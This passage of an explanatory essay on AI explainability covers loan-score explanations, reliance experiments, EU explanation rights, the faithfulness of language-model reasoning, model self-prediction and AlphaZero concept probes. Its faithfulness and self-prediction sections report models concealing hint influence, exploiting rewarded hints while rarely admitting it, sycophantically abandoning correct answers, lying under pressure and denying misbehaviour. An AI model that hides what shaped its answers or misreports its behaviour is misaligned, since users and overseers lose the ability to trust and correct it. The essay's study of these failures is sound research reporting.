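| Feature weights | Compared with the average applicant, you lost 45 points for late payments, 25 for your short time at your address and 20 for your income. | How much would have had to change |
| What-if | You would have got the loan with one late payment fewer, or with €3,750 more income. | Why the bank cares about these things |
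| Reason | You paid late twice in three years, so we weren't confident that you would repay on time. | That her address and income also counted |

All three explanations are true, but none of them answers every question Lucie might have. Suppose her neighbour earns the same and has also paid late twice, but got the loan because he has lived in his flat for ten years, which brings him to 630 points. The late payments don't explain why the bank accepted him and not her. The difference is how long each has lived at their address, which the reason-giving explanation left out.

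A what-if explanation isn't necessarily good advice either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from "recourse", the easiest set of actions that would change the outcome, taking into account how one change affects others. Lucie can't undo a late payment. She could look for a job that pays €4,000 more, but that wouldn't be enough if she had to move house for it, because she would lose the 5 points for her year at the old address and end up with 596.

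### Simple models, approximations and rationales

The bank could explain Lucie's score easily because its formula was simple to begin with. Weld and Bansal describe a more flexible type of model that people can still inspect:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here y is the prediction and β₀ is a starting value. Each f_j is a curve that shows how one factor, such as age, raises or lowers the prediction, and each f_ij shows the joint effect of two factors, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma had this form, with 56 such components. An expert who spotted the problem could fix it by setting the asthma component to zero. The age curve also showed risk rising suddenly at 86 and dropping after 100, perhaps because doctors treat patients differently at those ages.

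Models simple enough for people to understand directly do much worse than neural networks on text, sound and images, which can involve millions of features. Engineers usually explain a neural network by fitting a simpler model that imitates it. A method called LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model that gives most weight to the copies closest to the original. With a photograph, it alters whole patches, because single pixels mean nothing to people. The simple model is meant to be accurate for that photograph and similar ones, but it may be quite wrong elsewhere. Weld and Bansal point out that any such simplification is less than fully faithful to the network, while a complete account would be too complex to understand.

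Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues tried explanations that were closer to how people talk. They had people think aloud while playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road, and trained a neural network to produce similar remarks about a game-playing program's moves. These remarks, which they called rationales, might say that the frog moved left to avoid a truck, which anyone can understand. But the network that wrote the remark was separate from the program that chose the move, so the truck may have had nothing to do with the choice. Chatbots now routinely explain their answers in this conversational style, and whether the explanations reflect how they reached those answers is a separate question.

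### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

If any explanation helps, a short, completely accurate formula should. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its estimates. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, but gave the same estimates for ordinary apartments either way.

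People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's estimates, but they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model's estimate was far too high. The apartment had no true price, but nobody would pay that much for the extra bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than those who couldn't.

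Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people had overlooked how odd the apartment was because the formula gave them too much to take in. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out its unusual combination of rooms, and the difference nearly disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they heard about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw it in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the bathrooms.

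*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in much of the earlier evidence in favour of explanations. Several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but in these studies the AI would have done better still without the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will look like an improvement.

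Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school entrance test. After screening, each version of the experiment had about 100 participants. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, so the two together did better than either alone. When the AI also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer, accuracy was 88%.

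The overall result was similar on the other two tasks. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. For the reviews, even highlights a researcher chose by hand brought no significant improvement, so better explanations of the same kind would probably not have helped. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious to people, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

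### Explanations from language models

Language models usually give supporting details with an answer, even when the user doesn't ask for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call these details an explanation, though the details are meant to justify the answer, not to show how the model arrived at it. In their experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answers included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

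| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants agree more with both right and wrong answers, although the increase was smaller for wrong ones. Sources made participants agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though they clicked a link only about a quarter of the time.

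Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation or sources, they wanted to ask one 71% of the time when Theta was right and 65% when it was wrong. With an explanation, the figure was 28% whether Theta was right or wrong.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged whether a language model had correctly solved problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either the model's written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

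People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, which is little better than guessing. A one-sided argument raised these figures to 74% and 58%. When people saw arguments for and against, they accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate for wrong answers in any format.

This is promising, but each group had only 25 people, so the drop from 54% to 47% is a difference of about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for it. Their figures also don't support their conclusion that the model's written reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Compared with the group that saw no explanation, people who saw the reasoning accepted more of the right answers (75%) and no more of the wrong ones (54%). In earlier work by Bansal and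 colleagues, highlighting the evidence for both possible verdicts on a review did not significantly improve people's decisions.

Warnings have had mixed results too. According to the survey of earlier research in *PaperTrail* (2026), people rely less on wrong answers when the software marks uncertain words or withholds a direct answer. But these measures often take extra time, and they don't reliably make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

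### When an explanation makes checking easier

Three of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, it answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader can compare the two numbers and see that the share is only about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this than when there was no explanation.

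An explanation can help people catch mistakes if it gives them something they can check with less effort than working out the answer themselves. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely improve decisions because they rarely allow this kind of check. A line drawn through a maze does allow it. Finding the way out of a large maze takes time, but following the line takes only a moment, and it is obvious if the line goes through a wall. In maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people's overreliance on the AI depended on how hard the task was and how much effort it took to use the explanation.

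This also accounts for the less encouraging results. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the review to know whether it is positive. Someone who can't follow the physics can't use a page of it to check the AI's answer. The note about the odd apartment showed people where to look, though it explained nothing about the model.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main ways to reduce overreliance on AI, which are getting users to consider the evidence for themselves and helping them understand the system and how reliable it is. Some designers prefer the first. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task.

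### Letting people ask further questions

Lucie's question about her neighbour shows why one explanation is seldom enough. Weld and Bansal argue that even a system with a good picture of its user can't foresee every question, and that a simplified explanation always raises the suspicion that it hides something important. They propose letting people question an explanation until they are satisfied. Users should be able to ask why the system did not give some other answer, or request more detail about cases like their own. They could also ask which training examples mattered most and what the smallest change is that would alter the result. They should be able to change the terms the explanation uses, try a different input, and correct the model if they find a mistake.

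In one illustration, an image classifier correctly labels a picture as a fish, but the explanation suggests that it relied on the sea anemones in the background. The user asks for the training pictures that most influenced the decision. These also contain sea anemones, but the system seems to have recognised a clownfish. The user then tests the explanation by removing the background and submitting the picture again.

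*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a version of this idea with 306 people, who decided whether applicants deserved a loan. They decided first on their own, then again after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some got only the advice. Others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including the weight the AI gave each factor and answers to what-if questions. They did this through a dashboard, one of two chatbots with fixed menus, or a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and accepted questions in the user's own words.

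People with explanations agreed with the AI more often (85 to 89% of the time, compared with 74% for those without), but their decisions were not significantly more accurate (63 to 67%, compared with 62%). When participants had first made the right decision and then received wrong advice, those without explanations kept their decision 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with the GPT-4 chatbot. The chatbot group had the lowest rate even though they spent almost three times as long on the study as those without explanations.

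The paper's abstract says that conversation improved understanding, but the main test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the menu-based chatbots. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot did worst on the study's one objective measure of understanding, which compared the factors they considered important with those that most influenced the AI's output. This is a rough measure, because people who understood the AI well might still have considered other factors more important.

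Weld and Bansal may still be right. Participants could ask about the AI's reasoning but had no independent way to find out whether the applicant would repay. Asking questions may help much more when the answers are easy to check, as with the fish.

### The feeling of understanding

He and colleagues suspect that their explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the psychologists' term for people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. People can have the same illusion about human decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked about 400 people how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among people who first had to explain the process in detail, the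 averages were 3.22 and 3.03. The same pattern appeared when they asked other people about recruiters and radiologists.

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would decide and assume that the judge decides in a similar way. To test this, they told some participants that assessing a defendant is easy for ordinary people and others that it is very hard. After trying to explain the process, those told it was easy lowered their rating of how well they understood the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for the others. What participants had been told made no significant difference to the change in their ratings for the algorithm. In another experiment, people had less of an illusion of understanding a radiologist after thinking about how they differed from the radiologist.

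These ratings measure how well people feel they understand, and modesty alone might lead someone to give a lower rating after a failed explanation. But the results do suggest a risk in treating machines as if they had intentions. If an explanation sounds like a person's, users may fill in the rest from their own experience and feel that they understand the machine, whether or not they can predict what it will do. This is still a guess, because Bonezzi and colleagues did not test machines that talk like people.

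A person's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it worked. People in Palod and colleagues' study rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. Zerilli's prediction test is more informative. Lucie's explanations would pass it if she could work out that a third late payment would lower her score to 555.

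### The right to an explanation in European law

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This is a kind of feature-weight explanation, but it didn't tell her whether any particular fact had helped or hurt her. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was not enough.

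The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm alone does not meet this requirement. The Court suggests that it could be appropriate to give a what-if explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

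A plausible rationale made up afterwards would presumably not be enough, because the description must cover what the firm actually did. The explanation also has to enable people to challenge the decision, and the experiments on reliance provide little evidence about whether explanations do this. If the bank had recorded one of Lucie's late payments by mistake, the what-if explanation would show her that correcting it would be enough to get the loan. She could then contest the refusal successfully, even if the explanation made her no better at judging the bank's other decisions.

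Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection rule, it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. The industry association Leaseurope notes that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, except when it is used to detect fraud.

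It is unclear whether people can already use this right in December 2026. A recent amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems on that list until 2 December 2027. But the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on the face of it the right took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. However, the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that until those sections apply, no system counts as high-risk and nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86.

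## Whether language models can explain themselves

Someone who uses a chatbot can ask it why it gave an answer, or what it would do in some other situation, without needing a legal right to an explanation. The chatbot will usually reply in clear, confident sentences, but it is much harder to find out whether the reply is true.

### Where the reply comes from

A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation one token at a time. The conversation includes its earlier answer, but the model can explain that answer without consulting a record of how it reached it. The model has learned from many examples of people giving reasons, so it can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. It may give a different reason if the user asks again.

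*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that asking a language model for an explanation can influence its decision. A user who asks for a recommendation with reasons may therefore get a different recommendation from a user who asks only for the recommendation.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is a more credible explanation of the answer because the model reads it while producing the answer and may depend on it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) nevertheless treats it as closer to a commentary on the model's computation than to the computation itself. It also describes evidence that models depend more on the written steps when a problem takes more computation, so a model may need them for a long calculation but can name the capital of France without them.

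### An answer swayed by a hint

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what produced the output. In a small example from *CRoS* (2026), seven models correctly gave 1 as the next number in a sequence, but all switched to 0 when the prompt included a hint that the answer was 0. Most justified 0 without mentioning the hint, so a reader would have seen a tidy argument with no sign of where the answer came from. One of the exceptions wrote that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer". Its answer was just as wrong, but its explanation would give a reader reason to doubt it.

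Researchers test faithfulness by giving a model many multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint. If the model switches its answer to the hinted option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers where the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran such a test with six kinds of hint, including the user's own opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and improperly obtained information. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign of faithfulness. When Anthropic trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models exploited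 them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Older models did worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 39% in the other study, which shows how much these figures depend on the hints and on what counts as acknowledging them.

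Young repeated Anthropic's test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers trained a model than on its size. When the hint was the user's opinion, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. Ordinary users give such hints by accident whenever they mention what they think. These percentages are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

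The models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, according to a keyword count. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and mostly contain arguments for the chosen option. In either case, a user who reads only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

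Newer models still have this problem. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some changes to the prompt substantially altered the models' decisions without appearing in their stated reasons, though this varied greatly with the type of change. At one stage, 92% to 100% of the reasons appealed to expected value (the average result of a choice), so that reason cannot show what made the difference in a particular case.

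### Influences that nobody planted

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that hint tests depend on models falling for the hints, which happens less often as models improve and leaves fewer cases to study. A hint is also only one kind of influence, and a model could learn to report hints while leaving out all other influences.

Researchers can test for unfaithful reasoning without using hints by asking a model a question and its reverse, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. If the model answers yes to both, at least one of its arguments must be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models that gave the same answer to both questions and justified it with different reasoning each time.

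*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes of odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had explained some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when the code gives numbers from 2 to 11. The researchers had another AI edit the prompt and count how often the mistake recurred. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 replies with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 when "max" and "min" were changed to "a" and "b". Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

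A model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. A user who disliked the gloomy version would probably not have suspected that the original phrase was the cause.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict a model's answers, even if they can't establish exactly what produced an answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a model's answer and explanation, predicts its answer to a changed question, and gets a point if the prediction is right. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, the person will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

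In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it would not be hard to find. The explanation was factually sound but misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

Chen and colleagues measured the precision of an explanation as

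$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

where C is the set of changed questions to which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is the person's prediction and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The term in the sum is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 84% when it wrote them after answering and 81% when it reasoned first, so writing the reasoning first brought no clear benefit. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no connection with its precision (the correlation was about 0.02). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to make it more predictable.

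A precision of 84% may owe little to the explanation, because a person who knows the right answer can often guess what the model will say. Mayne and colleagues corrected for this by having predictors guess both with and without the explanation. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

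Here A is the predictors' accuracy. If an explanation raises it from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30% of the possible improvement. The researchers asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, then changed one or two details in the profile. Every model showed a gain, from 11% to 37%. The gain was largest for questions about diabetes, at 43%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

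Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could go straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, so that principle clearly hadn't decided its choice.

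The predictors in this study were language models, and people may benefit much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions before and after reading its explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas language models doing a similar task gained about 15 to 30 percentage points. The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although seeing each question a second time may have contributed.

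The volunteers did best when an explanation included a rule that also applied to the new question. They sometimes inferred too much from a detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded that the model would describe police work as dangerous.

Most requests to chatbots don't have a yes-or-no answer, which limits what a reader can predict from any explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't infer the wording.

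### Training models to explain themselves

If good explanations make a model easier to predict, developers can reward a model for giving them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first one's answers to changed questions. When the change removed a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", training improved a measure of the second model's accuracy by 35 points. For more general changes, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The benefit also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer.

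Training can also make explanations out of date, because it changes the behaviour the model is learning to explain. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this by training a model on correct explanations of its earlier behaviour while limiting how far its behaviour drifted. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 63 to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without this limit, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

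Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of prompt not included in the training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words, which would be more useful to ordinary people, had mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

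These studies bear on whether models have privileged access, meaning information about their own workings that they can use but an outside observer cannot get from their behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found some evidence that they do. A model's own explanations achieved 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the possible improvement than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models learn to explain their own internal computations better than other models do.

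Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. When they trained one model on data about another, it predicted the other's behaviour as well as a model trained on data about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model may explain its own internal states better simply because they are already in a form it can process, while another model would need them translated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were no better at guessing how much randomness the software used to pick their own tokens than at guessing it for other models. The question is still open, but any advantage seems too small for a layperson to rely on.

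### What models say they would do

People also ask chatbots what they would do in general, such as whether they would lie under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' answers to such questions with what the models did. They used nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve models, counting twice the three which they ran both with and without reasoning.

To measure sycophancy, for instance, they asked each model 20 exam questions in every subject. Whenever a model answered correctly, a simulated user insisted that a different option was right. They recorded how often the model gave up its correct answer in each subject. Other tests measured whether models would choose a wrong exam answer that earned more points, lie under pressure from a prompt, or break an airline's rules for an insistent customer.

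They then asked the models to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with its behaviour across situations, and 0 would mean no such relation.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its statement about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its statement about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
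| Its statement about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its statement about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' statements about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions improved when they saw the exact questions, but not when they were asked about themselves. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance, so the two statements were about equally informative. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with the behaviour of every model in the study. On average, the correlation was only 0.02 higher for the model's own behaviour than for the others'. They conclude that the models based their predictions on a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI.

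This result is more informative for some tests than for others. The models mostly found the same exam subjects hard, so each model had almost nothing distinctive to know about its own accuracy. But they differed greatly in which situations led them to break the airline's rules, and their statements about themselves predicted little there as well.

Models did answer differently about themselves in one respect, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general. The gap was still 9 points when they saw the exact questions. A chatbot's assurance that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence, and a user may get a less flattering estimate by asking what AI assistants usually do.

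The larger models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. Some of them behaved so well on certain tests that there was no variation to predict, and they may have recognised that they were being tested. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved only narrow kinds of self-prediction and also changed how they behaved.

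These findings are compatible with the more favourable ones of Mayne and colleagues, who studied models' explanations of a single decision they had just made. Smolin and Wilder's models likewise gave useful probabilities when asked about a particular patient. A statement about how a model behaves in general has to cover many situations beyond the one it has been given. Laypeople will probably learn more by asking a chatbot about the case at hand than by asking how it generally behaves.

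### People invent reasons too

It may be unfair to expect machines to explain themselves better than people do. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician, point out that people can't inspect their own brain circuits either. People often confabulate, making up a plausible account of why they did something and sincerely believing it. For example, a manager who hires the most charming candidate may say she chose the candidate for their experience, without realising that charm decided it.

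Chater and Myers argue that people cope anyway because they test each other's reasons. They ask what would have changed a decision, compare statements made at different times and challenge each other on contradictions. Chater and Myers propose that users question AI systems in the same way and judge them by how well their answers hold up.

This argument is partly convincing, because an explanation can be useful without being a faithful record of a computation, as the gains in prediction show. But Chater and Myers accept that people have better grounds for trusting one another's reasons, because they have similar brains, bodies and experiences. People also know that others may hold them to the principles they state, while a chatbot may keep no trace of a stated principle from one conversation to the next.

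How the user asks also matters a lot. Someone who has told a chatbot that their landlord is in the wrong could ask whether this opinion affected its advice, but the reply would be another generated explanation. They would learn more by starting a new conversation without the opinion and seeing whether the advice changes. This hint test needs no technical skill, and it is easier to do with a chatbot than with a person, who would remember the first conversation (some chatbots do too, unless the user turns their memory off). Answers vary by chance, so one repetition proves little, but several with the same result are good evidence.

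Cross-examination within a single conversation is riskier. Chater and Myers credit a system for correcting itself when challenged, but the sycophancy tests measured how often models gave up correct answers because a user objected. When a user presses a chatbot until it changes its answer, the change may be a correction or a new error.

Consistent answers can also mislead. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models described themselves in much the same way each time they were asked. On some tests they almost always denied that they would misbehave, whatever they actually did, so comparing their denials would not have revealed any misbehavior. Chater and Myers themselves warn that a system could pass every consistency check and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive its user.

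Users therefore have to compare what a model says with what it does. This is easy for advice but harder for an agent that can spend money or delete files, because few people would risk the damage to test it. When nobody can measure a model's behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend looking at how similar models have behaved, or asking the model about AI agents in general.

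## Learning from systems that play better than any human

Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice can often ask a person who knows more, but no such person exists when a system does its task better than anyone alive. People can still understand the system's output to different degrees. Suppose, for example, that a computer factors 8,051 into 83 × 97. Anyone with a calculator can check that this is right. To see why it is right, it helps to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², because a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b). A person who understands this may also be able to factor another number the same way, such as 2,491, which is 50² − 3² and therefore 47 × 53.

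These abilities don't always occur together. A strong chess player can often find a good move without being able to explain why it is good. Even checking a move by a superhuman chess or Go program is difficult, because no quick calculation, like multiplying 83 by 97, can confirm that a single move is good. An amateur can ask another program whether the move was good, but then has to trust that program instead.

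### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It had never seen a human game, so it might have come to represent chess in a way that no human player would recognise. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) investigated this by looking for human chess concepts inside its neural network. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, co-wrote the paper.

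When the network processes a position, each of its 20 main layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 positions from human games and had a program calculate the value of a concept in each one, such as how safe the king was. They then trained a "probe", a simple predictor that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a concept measured on a scale, training chose the weights w and the constant b to minimise

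$$\sum (w^{\top} z + b - c)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where z is the list of activations, c is the concept's true value and the sum runs over the positions. The last term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on only a few of the activations. AlphaZero itself stayed unchanged. If the probe then predicts the concept well in new positions, the layer must contain that information in an easily readable form.

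A probe might also succeed because the concept is obvious from the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained probes on the raw positions and on a network with random weights, and these probes mostly did poorly. Probes on the trained network could recover many human concepts at least in part, most of them only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The probes' accuracy usually rose through the first ten or so layers and then levelled off.

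AlphaZero's evaluation of positions also developed in an order that a chess teacher might recognise. It first came to depend on material, meaning which pieces each side has left, and later on king safety and how freely the pieces could move. After 128,000 training steps, the relative values it gave the pieces were close to those that human players use. Before seeing these results, Kramnik compared games between early versions of AlphaZero and also noticed that it grasped material before king safety.

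In other ways, AlphaZero's play developed differently from that of humans. In recorded human games, players at first overwhelmingly preferred one opening move and adopted others over the centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely, then narrowed them down. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In one famous opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. AlphaZero strongly favored one reply in two of four runs and the other in the remaining two. An explanation of why "AlphaZero" plays a certain move may therefore apply only to the version from one training run.

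A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. For example, the probes could read a measure called "imbalance" from the early layers, but this measure played almost no part in AlphaZero's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues also studied the network without its search. They found that human concepts mainly helped explain the earlier layers, and that most activity patterns in the later ones remained unexplained.

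### Extracting new concepts

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. Ordinary probes could not be used for this, because they need examples that a person has already labelled.

They started from AlphaZero's search. In any position, AlphaZero prefers one line of play and rejects others. If it has a reason for this, something about the positions in the preferred line should differ from those in the rejected ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of numbers v, which one can picture as a direction in the network's activity, that captures the difference:

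$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

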